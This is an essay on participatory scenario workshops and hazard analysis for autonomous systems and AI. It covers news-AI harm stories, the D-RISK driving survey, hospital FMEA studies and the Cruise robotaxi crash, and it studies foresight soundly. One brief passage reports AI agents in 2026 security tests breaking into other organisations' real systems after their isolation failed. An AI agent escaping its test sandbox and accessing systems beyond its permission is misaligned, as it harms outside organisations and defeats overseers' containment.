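In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) offer a way to collect scenarios from people with very different relationships to a technology. They provide a guidebook and present the method as one of several tools for regulators and companies that have to assess the risks of AI.

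The organisers choose which groups to invite, which can include developers, people who use the technology at work, and members of the public, including marginalised groups. They explain what the technology can do, where it fails, how it seems to be developing, and what makes a good story. Each participant then writes a story alone about a future in which the technology affects somebody. Writing alone lets a cleaner contribute without having to interrupt an engineer, as they might in a meeting. Afterwards, participants say what could prevent the harm, and the organisers may ask whether a proposed rule would change the story.

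Researchers then read all the stories, mark the harms and group them into themes. They can count how many stories mention each harm, but they keep quotations next to the counts so that a regulator can see what the harm looked like to the person who described it.

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) used this approach in *Anticipating impacts* to study generative AI in the news. In August and September 2023, they recruited 156 EU residents through an online panel. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third were content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third worked in information technology. Each wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters for £11, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth. The researchers removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed signs of a chatbot's help, which left 119.

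### What the three groups foresaw

The survey allows a rough comparison between lay people and professionals. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the harms in the stories into 50 kinds and recorded which groups had mentioned each kind. Counting their entries for four of the themes gives this result:

| | News consumers | Content creators | Technology developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories analysed | 35 | 41 | 43 |
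| Kinds of harm to well-being (of 4) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Kinds of harm to jobs and income (of 5) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Kinds of damage to the quality of news (of 16) | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Kinds of damage to trust in the news (of 5) | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The news consumers thought of more ways for people to get hurt than the professionals did, while the professionals knew more ways for journalism to go wrong. Nine of the 50 kinds of problem, including job loss, misinformation and polarisation, came up in all three groups. Eleven came up only among the news consumers, compared with four or five for each of the other groups, even though the news consumers wrote the fewest stories. One of the eleven was mental harm, such as the distress of being harassed online with faked images.

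The groups also proposed different remedies. Technical ones, such as software patches and automated fact-checkers, were by far the most common among the technology developers. All three groups suggested regulation or lawsuits about equally often. This supports the participatory view, because a team that had asked only developers would have collected mostly software fixes.

The comparison has a serious flaw, however. Participants in a trial run had trouble imagining unfamiliar characters, so the researchers told each group to write about a main character from that group. A reader who writes about a reader will naturally focus on the reader's distress. The instructions may therefore explain some of the differences that seem to come from what each group knows.

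The categories also overlap. According to the list, only developers mentioned hacking and only news consumers mentioned cybersecurity, but the news consumers' example of cybersecurity is a radio station that criminals had hacked. The groups were more alike than their names suggest. The "technology developers" had given information technology as their sector, so they were not necessarily AI experts, and 84 of the 119 writers had at least a bachelor's degree.

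Any one group's stories would have missed at least 17 of the 50 kinds of harm. More stories from the same group would have covered some of the missing kinds, but the survey data are not enough to tell how many. Researchers could find out by giving everyone the same main character, collecting the same number of stories from each group, and having people sort the harms without knowing who wrote which story.

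### Near misses from the road

People can describe what happened to them at a junction without understanding AI. D-RISK, a £3 million British project, used this kind of knowledge to build a library of driving situations for testing and training self-driving cars. Its partners were the software company dRISK.ai, the engineering firm Claytex, Imperial College London and the consultancy DG Cities. They were looking for "edge cases", which DG Cities' *D-Risk Survey Edge Case Survey* describes as rare events that are unpredictable or complex and could cause an accident.

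Between December 2020 and February 2021, 1,034 people answered the project's online survey. The organisers asked them to describe a situation on the road, what they and others did, and how it ended. People sent in 411 edge cases. About 120 of these (30%) were near misses, which the developers could not have found in official records because accident reports leave them out. These near misses are the project's strongest evidence for asking the public.

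It is harder to tell how much the stories improved the cars. According to Traffic Technology Today, the team combined them with millions of hours of traffic-camera and dashcam footage, hundreds of thousands of accident reports, and a technique for predicting failures. D-RISK claims that cars trained with its programme reacted to high-risk situations six times faster, but this figure doesn't isolate the contribution of the 411 stories.

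The stories also depend on who tells them. One example in DG Cities' *D-RISK* is a man in an electric wheelchair who "suddenly pulled out onto the road without warning". This is an onlooker's description. The man himself might have said (this is a guess) that a van was parked across the pavement. The useful lesson for a self-driving car would then be to expect wheelchair users to come out from behind parked vans. The definition of an edge case also limits which stories are told, because it leaves out routine events, such as a blocked pavement that somebody meets every morning.

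D-RISK's public workshops had a different purpose. Houghton and Raja's *How to make self-driving cars safe* describes sessions in Southampton, Nottingham and London where members of the public listened to specialists, compared self-driving cars with lifts and aeroplanes, and designed their own vehicles. People in Southampton talked about driving and cycling on narrow roads, and people in London talked about public transport. Participants asked for features and safeguards including access to camera footage, voice controls, and an independent body to oversee the companies. Houghton and Raja report no step-by-step accounts of how a car might hurt somebody.

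The project's later findings are also about attitudes. Houghton's *What makes a self-driving vehicle feel safe?* summarises a survey of 651 people, in which fewer than a fifth thought it would be safe to travel in a self-driving vehicle at night and 48.4% thought independent software audits would have a positive effect on trust. A regulator can use these numbers, but an engineer cannot turn them into a requirement for the car. An earlier British project, GATEway, also studied attitudes. Its *RCA Summer Workshop Report* covers eight workshops in 2016 where participants, including non-drivers and people with additional needs, shared their hopes and fears about driverless vehicles.

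People who attend such meetings can supply scenarios. At a public dialogue that the UK Department for Transport commissioned in 2018 and 2019, one man said that his wife's guide dog had met a small delivery robot in Milton Keynes and both were confused. The designers of a cloakroom robot could use that story immediately. A facilitator who wants more stories like it should ask people what has happened to them, as the D-RISK survey did, and ask separately what they think of the technology.

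### A card game about future vehicles

*The UnScripted Trip* (Yu, Berrio Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses random card draws to get people past their usual picture of a car journey. Players work in pairs at first. They draw one card for the vehicle's job, such as a police car or a shop on wheels, and another for its relationship with the main character, such as "sidekick" or "possessive partner". The organisers took the relationships from cars in films and other fiction. The pair then uses the cards to invent a person with a name and a history who is travelling somewhere that day.

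The pairs then join into groups of four to six and choose one of the stories to continue. They draw a card with an uncertain driving situation, such as an animal on the motorway. They spin one wheel to decide what the human does and another to decide how the vehicle responds. If the first wheel stops at "taking a nap" and the second at "request take-over", the car requests a take-over while the human is asleep. The players work out what goes wrong, how a designer could prevent it, and what rules the solution would need.

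The wheels are a clever way to counter designers' tendency to imagine passengers who behave conveniently. But Yu and colleagues wrote the driving situations themselves, drawing on their experience in the field, and they intend the game for researchers, designers and people from the industry. Players from outside a particular design team would still belong to the same profession, so they may share many of its assumptions about passengers. Yu and colleagues have pilot-tested the game and plan to survey participants at a half-day workshop for 20 to 30 people, but they do not yet report any results. The game might achieve more with taxi drivers, or with passengers who cannot drive.

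### A wheelchair user, a cleaner and a guest without a phone

The examples in this section illustrate what people other than the designers might bring to a workshop on the cloakroom. They are invented but based on the robots' actual requirements.

The swarm has to work on slopes of up to 20 degrees. An engineer will read this as a requirement for the motors, but a wheelchair user may notice that it lets robots onto wheelchair ramps, which are much gentler than 20 degrees. If a robot breaks down on a ramp, other guests can step over it, but she cannot. The Bristol rules keep robots away from the fire exit, but she still can't reach the exit if a robot is blocking the ramp that leads to it.

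A venue cleaner starts work when the guests have gone, and perhaps the operator as well. Her phone is in a staff locker, and the robots may not recognise a person without one, so they may not slow down near her. She wets the floor every night, which breaks the assumption of a dry environment. She also moves containers to mop underneath, so a robot may later look for somebody's coat in the wrong place.

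A guest who has never owned a smartphone would ask how he would get his coat back. The engineers had considered such people, but only to suggest keeping them out of the area. They might not have considered a couple who hand in two coats on one phone. If she goes home early with the phone, the robot, which can look only for that phone, can't find him to return his coat and the house keys in it.

An engineer could have thought of any of these problems, but the wheelchair user, the cleaner and the husband are more likely to think of them first because the problems affect them. The team could fix them without much difficulty by keeping robots off ramps, detecting people without relying on phones, and handing out paper tickets, as cloakrooms already do.

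### Objections

Critics reply that lay people do not know the system. A guest may worry that the robots will read the letters in a coat pocket, which they cannot do, and not know that the robots follow phones. Kieslich and colleagues propose briefing participants beforehand, but they admit that a slanted briefing produces equally slanted stories. Participants who are told too little write about machines that do not exist, but if the designers explain everything, participants may adopt the designers' view of the system, which leaves little point in inviting them.

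The D-RISK survey partly avoids the dilemma, because people describe events from their own lives and the engineers work out what a self-driving car would have done. A cloakroom workshop could do the same in two rounds. Cleaners and guests would first describe their worst evenings at a venue, before hearing anything about robots. The engineers would then explain the swarm, and both groups would go through each evening again with the robots added.

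Another objection is that stories can be vivid but unlikely. Kieslich and colleagues asked their writers for scenarios that were creative and specific as well as believable and plausible, and paid a bonus on that basis, so some drama was to be expected. In a few stories, characters harmed themselves. A memorable story can also get more of a company's attention than its probability deserves. The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* describes the purpose as imagining possible outcomes that can guide present decisions, not predicting the future accurately.

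That answer is good enough when a team is collecting scenarios, but it does not help a company that can afford only one safeguard. Counting how often a harm comes up cannot replace an estimate of its risk. Misinformation, for example, may have been common in the stories partly because people had been reading about it that summer. The team still has to judge the probability and severity of the lay scenarios, as it does for the engineers' scenarios. It should be slower to dismiss a lay scenario as implausible, since the judges may be relying on the same assumptions that the scenario contradicts. The objection is much weaker against near misses, because they have all happened at least once.

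The most damaging criticism of consultation is that it is often for show, and D-RISK provides some evidence for this. Its report describes undecided respondents as people who "could be persuaded" and concludes that some groups need tailored education about the technology. This suggests that the organisers wanted public acceptance as well as scenarios. A Design Informatics panel, *Exploring the risks of D-RISK*, discussed the tensions that arise when a commercial project asks the public for cases to train its algorithms. Many workshop participants told Houghton and Raja that they distrusted "big business".

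The team did put the public's stories into the library. A company can go further by recording whether each scenario led to a requirement or the team rejected it, and why. An outsider can then check whether a scenario such as the cleaner's wet floor changed anything. Kieslich and colleagues do not expect companies to do this sort of work voluntarily, and they want policymakers to make methods like theirs a compulsory part of impact assessment. A legal duty would lead to more consultation, though a company that consults only because it must may do it badly.

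Part of the reason is that organisers have to pay participants, recruit enough of them, and spend time analysing what they write. A company may prefer a cheaper substitute, such as a language model that plays the guest or a second team of engineers that attacks the design.

Even a well-funded exercise will miss people. About two-thirds of the respondents to D-RISK's first survey were men and about 60% were 55 or older, although 23% were disabled, a higher share than on most engineering teams. Kieslich and colleagues concede that some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part, and recommend building trust with them and including researchers from different cultural backgrounds. At the cloakroom, the cleaners work at night and would probably miss a workshop at ten in the morning, so the first step is to choose a time when they can attend.

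## How many real failures workshops foresee

All four workshop methods assume that experts, with the right help, can foresee a useful share of the failures a system will later have. Several sociologists and safety researchers have doubted this.

John Downer, a sociologist at Bristol who co-wrote the cloakroom study, argues that some accidents, which he calls epistemic accidents, happen because a well-founded belief turns out to be false. Engineers can't test a machine in every condition it will meet, so they rely on theories and on judgments about which tests resemble real use. Some of these will be wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. His best-known example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. The manufacturer had reason to think that a crack in the skin would open a small flap and let the pressure out safely. Instead, years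 of short flights in salty air had produced many small cracks, which joined up. If Downer is right, a better workshop would not have helped, because its experts would have held the same reasonable belief.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke describes "fantasy documents", plans for events that an organisation has no real ability to control. One was the oil industry's plan for a large tanker spill in Alaska, which described a clean-up on a scale that nobody had ever managed. The Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. Clarke thinks such plans mostly serve to reassure regulators, the public and often the planners themselves, though he doesn't accuse the planners of lying. A list of risk scenarios could likewise lead a regulator to conclude that the company has the hazards under control, even if nobody changed the design.

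David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex technology, describe an "envisioned world" problem, in which people introducing a new technology have to predict how it will change a workplace that does not exist yet. They say these predictions leave many details vague, differ from person to person and often conflict with research findings, and that the people who make them are too confident that nothing else will change. The easiest mistake is to picture today's workplace with the machine added. For example, experts imagining a cloakroom robot might picture guests who wait patiently, as they do now. But guests might learn within a week that the robot slows down for anybody near it, and teenagers might make a game of slowing it down.

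### Warnings that nobody joined up

Barry Turner, whose idea that disasters incubate for years influenced the guidelines for safety imagination, was more hopeful. When he read British public inquiry reports in the 1970s, he repeatedly found that somebody had known about the danger beforehand. Often several people or organisations each had part of the information, but nobody had put it together.

One of his cases is a 1968 collision at Hixon in Staffordshire, which involved early railway automation. The railway had replaced crossing keepers with barriers that came down shortly before a train arrived. An express hit a transporter that was still slowly crossing the line with a very heavy load. The haulage company had already had a near miss at another automatic crossing and had exchanged letters with the railway about it, but the crew at Hixon did not know that slow vehicles had to telephone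 the signalman first.

People who follow Turner can also read the Aloha accident as a case of missed warnings. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage, and a passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody. Downer would reply that such warnings look clear only once people know what they were warnings of.

Checking which failures workshops miss could help decide between the two views. If Turner is right, most of those failures should already be familiar to someone nearby, such as a nurse, a complaints clerk or a contractor, whereas if epistemic accidents are common, many should be new to everyone.

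### Two teams, one process

Some of the clearest data on how many real failures workshops foresee come from English hospitals. For *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) recruited 14 staff from two teaching hospitals and split them into two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Both teams used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two intravenous antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They followed the same ground rules and started and finished at the same points in the process.

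Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods at a clinic service in London for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team used SWIFT, the quick what-if method, and another used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The teams worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

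| | Antibiotics | Warfarin clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Method | FMEA for both teams | SWIFT for one team, HFMEA for the other |
| Time | Four 90-minute meetings each | 2 hours for SWIFT, 6 for HFMEA |
| Failures or risks listed | 50 and 50 | 61 and 72 |
| Full matches | 17 | 17 of the SWIFT risks, 16 of the HFMEA risks |
| Partial matches | Not counted separately | 11 of the SWIFT risks, 14 of the HFMEA risks |
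| Agreement on the most serious | No overlap between the teams' top fives | SWIFT fully matched none of HFMEA's 12 most serious risks |

The two lists in Shebl's study contain about 83 different failures, and each team found roughly a third of what the other found. Shebl gives the overlap as 17 out of 100, which understates it because the 100 counts each shared failure twice. At the warfarin clinic, if partial matches count as half, HFMEA found 37% of the SWIFT risks and SWIFT found 32% of the HFMEA risks.

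Potts and colleagues changed both the method and the people, so they could not tell which had caused the difference. Shebl changed only the people and got about the same overlap. The comparison is rough, because the processes and matching rules differed, but it suggests that a workshop's results depend heavily on who takes part and what they happen to think of that day.

The antibiotic teams also disagreed about priorities. They rated each failure on FMEA's three scales, each with a maximum of 10, and multiplied the scores, so the highest possible product was 1,000. For a drug being out of stock, one team's product was 16 and the other's was 210. A cutoff of at least 168 would have selected three failures from one team's list and 34 from the other's. The products also have no clear meaning, because a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad.

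More time might have helped. Each antibiotic team used 42 hours of staff time. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate from *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) that a typical hospital FMEA takes 96 hours. At the warfarin clinic, nine of the ten participants wanted a longer session.

Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT seems less effective than HFMEA, partly because only the HFMEA participants said that their workshop had revealed new hazards. But their own table shows that all five SWIFT participants also said they had learned of new hazards. SWIFT also seems to have found risks faster, with 61 in two hours compared with HFMEA's 72 in six, although the HFMEA team spent some of its time scoring the risks and deciding which needed further analysis.

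### What the hospitals already knew

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the antibiotic teams' lists against the hospitals' incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. They found 22 relevant incidents, of which 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed.

This is the most direct figure available for the share of real failures that a workshop identifies, but it does not quite measure foresight. The incidents had already happened in the hospitals where the participants worked, so the teams could identify them by remembering or hearing about them. The figure also combines the teams' two lists, so a single team might have identified fewer.

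Seven of the nine incidents that the teams missed were doses that the patient never received, the most commonly reported failure. HAZOP's guide word "no" or STPA's question about missing commands would probably have led the teams to it quickly. One team came close, giving its highest scores to doses delivered at the wrong time or rate and to delays while staff waited for test results. One could count a missed dose as an extreme delay, which would raise the number of incidents foreseen from 13 to 20 out of 22.

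The incident reports are also an imperfect standard. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital reporting system detected only about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records, so the 22 reports may be a small and unusual sample. The teams expected failures to be more frequent and more severe than the people who reported the incidents did, but the reporters knew how each incident had ended, while the teams had to imagine the result.

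Earlier investigations and interviews at the warfarin clinic had identified poor communication with family doctors and other services as a central problem, but both workshops' lists largely omitted it. Potts and colleagues attribute this to the diagram, which showed only the steps under the clinic's control, while the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment but left the subject off its final list because it did not fit the procedure. Neither group mentioned needle safety or hygiene, although the clinic takes blood samples.

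The evidence so far supports Turner, since somebody in the organisation already knew about each of these omissions. But the studies could hardly have shown anything else, because incident reports and interviews contain only what somebody has noticed. A failure that nobody knows about would be missing from both the workshop's list and the records, so the hospital studies can't show how common epistemic accidents are.

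### From hospitals to robots

The hospital participants described work they did every week. Nobody has ever worked a shift at the robot cloakroom, so its experts have to imagine the operator's job before they can imagine how it goes wrong. This is called the envisioned world problem, and it is a reason to expect a first workshop on a new autonomous system to identify a smaller share of failures than the hospital teams did.

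There are also reasons to expect robotics workshops to do better than the warfarin clinic's. None of the clinic's participants had used these methods before, whereas a robotics company can hire trained analysts and give them weeks to work. Hospital care is mostly human actions, and people can vary each step in many small ways, while a robot has a finite list of parts. Two competent teams would probably agree about what happens when a motor burns out, but they would be much less likely to agree about the operator, the guests and the event company.

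The 59% figure shouldn't be applied to robots. The low overlap probably does apply, at least to the human side of a system, so there is little reason to assume that one team's list is complete. The influence of the starting diagram almost certainly applies too, since an autonomous system usually depends on organisations outside its developer's control.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

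The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her at about 22 mph and left the scene. The collision threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. If the car had started braking at that moment, it would not have touched her. It braked about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel.

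The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over to the side of the road. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped because the software detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi pulled over because a self-driving car that runs into trouble is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which in practice means stopping somewhere stable. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent blamed errors about the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and the car's own position. The software mistook the collision for a side impact. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. Like the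 one-second delay in Uber's software, the pull-over was meant to make the car safer but made an accident worse.

Neither report lists the hazards in Cruise's analysis, because both treat safety engineering as outside their scope. But Exponent described the car as pulling over instead of making an emergency stop, so the engineers had evidently allowed for collisions after which the car must stay where it is. They do not seem to have planned for the car misidentifying the kind of collision it had been in.

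The law firm's report includes staff comments that it was "unrealistic" or an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian in such a crash. They had a point about the details. Few workshops would come up with a hit-and-run driver who knocks a pedestrian under the car in the next lane. But a useful scenario doesn't need those details. "The car hits somebody, misjudges what happened and moves while they are underneath" would cover this crash and many others. An analyst who asked when the command to pull over would be dangerous would have a fair chance of writing it down. (This is much easier to say after the crash. Before it, the same sentence might have been one of several hundred on a list.)

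It would be hard to call this an epistemic accident. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. The car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and its software had been tracking her on and off until just before the impact. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again.

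Turner's pattern also appeared after the crash. The contractors in Arizona seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise later said that California's vehicle regulator had suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the regulator, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting that morning. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. A workshop that considered only the car would have left out this organisational part of the failure, which is the sort of scenario SOTEC is meant to prompt.

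### Hazards that were on the list

In late 2025, after American regulators began an investigation, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they kept driving around stopped school buses. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing the road. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, mentions the recall as an example of a car that senses its surroundings correctly but then makes a bad plan.

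Her account does not cover Waymo's hazard analysis, but this hazard was easy to foresee, because the rule is in the traffic code and American learner drivers study it. The engineers are unlikely to have missed it. It is much more likely that the software did not apply the rule reliably in some situations. More workshops would not have fixed the software, although participants might have asked what such a bus looks like from an awkward angle, or when its warning lights have only just come on.

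Cummings also gives a rough overall measure of the industry's foresight. She sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four types. About half followed possible false detections, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the vehicle behind runs into it. Another 33% involved unexpected actions by other people, and she puts the Cruise crash in this group. Missed detections accounted for 10% and planning mistakes for 7%. She writes that developers had anticipated only these last two types, which together make up 17% of the crashes.

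The figure is poorly supported, though it would be a dismal result if accurate. Cummings gives no source for what the developers had anticipated, and in the same article she says that researchers have long known that these cars can detect obstacles that do not exist. Her account of the Cruise crash also differs from Koopman's in at least one detail. She writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds before it happened. In Koopman's timeline, taken from Exponent's report, the predicted paths of the other car and the pedestrian pointed to a possible collision 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and the software did not consider that possibility.

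A more basic problem with counting crashes is that hazards cause few crashes or none if developers foresee them and deal with them. Suppose a workshop finds 90 of a system's 100 hazards, and the engineers eliminate 80 of those. That leaves ten hazards the workshop found and ten it missed. If all of them are equally likely to cause a crash, only half the crashes will have been foreseen, even though the workshop found 90% of the hazards. Accident statistics therefore understate how much a workshop foresaw, and they understate it more when engineers eliminate more of the hazards it found.

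Some failures begin with an assumption that analysts state and then stop examining. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents undergoing security tests had broken into real systems belonging to other organisations. The tests relied on isolating the agents from the outside world, and the isolation failed. Leaks in test environments are a familiar kind of failure, so the useful question for a workshop would have been what the agents could do if the isolation failed.

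### How to measure foresight

To measure how many failures a workshop foresaw, the team needs a list that it cannot change afterwards and a record of events kept by people who have not seen the list. For the cloakroom, the team could deposit its dated scenarios with a regulator or a university before the first public evening. Staff would then log every stoppage, complaint and near miss for a year. Near misses matter because serious injuries should be too rare to give a useful count. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 workshop in Kraków where specialists also wanted safety assessments to use near misses, though their aim was to prevent later accidents.

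The log should also include the times a safeguard worked. If a fire alarm sounds and the robots clear the exit as designed, the team foresaw a failure and prevented it. Leaving these cases out would repeat the mistake of judging foresight by crashes alone.

Independent judges would then match the log to the list, though they may disagree about what counts as a match. When two of the warfarin researchers first compared the SWIFT and HFMEA lists, their agreement on which risks matched was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They improved it by adding a category for partial matches and discussing their disagreements. It would be better to write the matching rules before anyone knows the results, and to reject scenarios so vague that they fit almost anything, such as "a robot causes a delay."

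To compare methods, researchers would need many teams. Shebl had two teams use the same method, and Potts and colleagues had one team use each of two methods. With ten or more teams per method, assigned at random and given equal time, researchers could begin to distinguish differences between methods from differences between people. One group of teams should use no structured method, because neither hospital study shows whether the structured methods did better than an ordinary conversation.

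Failures that appear in the log but not on the list would help settle the argument between Downer and Turner. Researchers could give judges the documents that existed before the system opened, along with descriptions of real and invented incidents, and ask whether the documents contained a warning of each one. If the judges found warnings for the invented incidents as often as for the real ones, they would be reading meaning into the documents with hindsight. If they found clear warnings mainly for the real ones, that would support Turner's view. Real incidents with no warning anywhere might be epistemic accidents.

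Clarke's suspicion is simpler to test, by recording whether each scenario changed the design, staffing or budget. If a company produced a long list and changed nothing because of it, the list was a fantasy document in his sense, however many of its scenarios later came true.

As a smaller first step, robotaxi companies could file their hazard lists with a regulator before launch. After a crash like the one in San Francisco, investigators could check whether the list had included a person under a stopped car. Companies would probably object that if a listed hazard later injured someone, the list could be used against them in court. They might write vaguer lists as a result, so the regulator would have to keep the filings confidential or give companies some legal protection for what they disclose.

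## Where assumptions and professional bias enter

The two hospital teams that analysed the same antibiotics listed mostly different possible failures, partly by chance. A third and fourth team would have found some of what the first two missed. Other distortions affect every team in the same way, so further workshops would miss the same failures.

These distortions have three causes. An untested assumption is a claim the analysis takes as true without checking. It can mislead people with excellent judgment, because they reason correctly from a false premise. An individual bias is a slant in one person's judgment that may come from what they remember, how they trained or who pays them. A group effect appears only when people work together. To tell the causes apart, a facilitator can ask whether the distortion would be removed by a test or site visit, which suggests an untested assumption,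 by replacing a participant, which suggests an individual bias, or by having the same people work separately, which suggests a group effect.

| Cause | Where it comes from | Cloakroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Untested assumption | Ideas about users | Every guest carries a phone |
| Untested assumption | Ideas about supervisors | One operator can watch twenty robots |
| Untested assumption | Trust in simulation | Real robots move aside as far as simulated ones do |
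| Individual bias | Memory | A safety officer who once saw a battery fire rates fire above everything else |
| Individual bias | Training or employer | The event company's manager regards nine-hour shifts as normal |
| Individual bias | Overconfidence | An engineer is certain that the stop signal reaches every robot |
| Group effect | Taking turns | A cleaner forgets her point while two engineers discuss cameras |
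| Group effect | Pressure to agree | Nobody contradicts a senior engineer who says that ramps are no problem |

The causes mix in practice. Professional bias often takes the form of an assumption that seems too obvious to mention.

### Before the first question

Somebody, usually a designer, draws the boundary of the system before the other participants arrive. *Facts vs. Fears*, by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), describes several cases in which experts overlooked a route to disaster, including two that involve boundaries. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, engineers had not separated the cables that controlled several safety systems, and a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core.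 A team that studied only the cargo compartment or one cooling system could have worked carefully and found nothing wrong.

Other cases involve assumptions about people. Dams and levees make a flood plain feel safe, so people build on it. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is larger than before. An engineer who assumed that people would stay where they were would have forecast a smaller loss. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators repeatedly misread the state of the reactor because their training was inadequate and the control room was badly designed. Anyone who relied on those operators as a safeguard had assumed that they would read the reactor's state correctly.

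The cloakroom has an unsettled assumption of this kind. Winter and colleagues have the robots receive belongings from a human attendant in one passage, but have a guest put the coat into the container in another. An attendant does this hundreds of times and learns what 2 kg feels like, while a guest does it once, perhaps with a laptop in the bag. Workshop participants could spend a whole afternoon with some picturing the attendant and others the guest.

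Assumptions about simulation are easier to check. In the Bristol simulator, robots spent more than a third less time in the red zone at the fire exit than real robots did, and three quarters less time in the surrounding amber zone. Winter and colleagues complain that much research on swarms is theoretical or relies on simulation, and so misses many of the conditions in which people and swarms meet.

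In *Sensitivity Auditing of Simulation Work for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sbaragli, Saltelli and Punzo (2025) looked for blind spots that come from beliefs modellers share. They interviewed modellers in i4Driving, a European project on self-driving cars, and sociologists who know the subject, and they consulted the project's members through a Delphi exercise. An ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see how its output changes. Sensitivity auditing also examines the assumptions built into the model's structure and the choices made in framing the problem.

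Their conference summary lists themes, such as how self-driving cars interact with vulnerable road users and what they might do to public transport, but no assumption that proved false. It supports auditing modellers' assumptions more than it shows what the modellers get wrong. One theme is the social factors that would help self-driving cars spread and the benefits of that spread. This wording assumes that the spread would be beneficial, which an audit might question.

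Bias can also enter through the choice of participants. In the early 1990s, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed American toxicologists. Those in industry tended to judge chemical risks lower than those in universities did, although they shared a discipline and much of the evidence. A later survey of British toxicologists found a similar split.

Surveys like these cannot show which side was right. They also cannot show whether people absorbed their employer's outlook or chose an employer who already shared theirs. The distinction matters little to a facilitator, because a workshop whose guests all come from one company will favor one side either way, and the guests will probably not notice. The Bristol team drew all three of its experts from a single project and acknowledged that its engineers' professional commitments had biased the work.

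### A car that will not start

The prompt a facilitator gives workshop participants is always incomplete. The classic experiment on incomplete prompts, *Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. Engineers draw such trees for nuclear reactors, but the one in the experiment was for a car that fails to start.

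The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each listed more detailed causes, such as loose terminals or a flooded carburettor. A seventh branch was labelled only "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips that a starting failure had delayed by at least a minute, and estimated how many delays came from each branch.

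One group of college students saw the full tree. For two other groups, the researchers removed three of the six branches without saying so. The instructions warned everybody that the categories shown probably did not cover all the possibilities. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

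| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | What "other" should have been | Part of the missing share that people moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

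The students reassigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. In the first pruned tree, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The last column, calculated from their figures, suggests the mechanics did somewhat better than that. They moved about two fifths of the missing share where it belonged, compared with about a sixth for students looking at the same tree. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference could be partly luck. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased. They still didn't correct fully, and the mechanics in the car study missed more than half of the gap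 in a subject they dealt with every working day.

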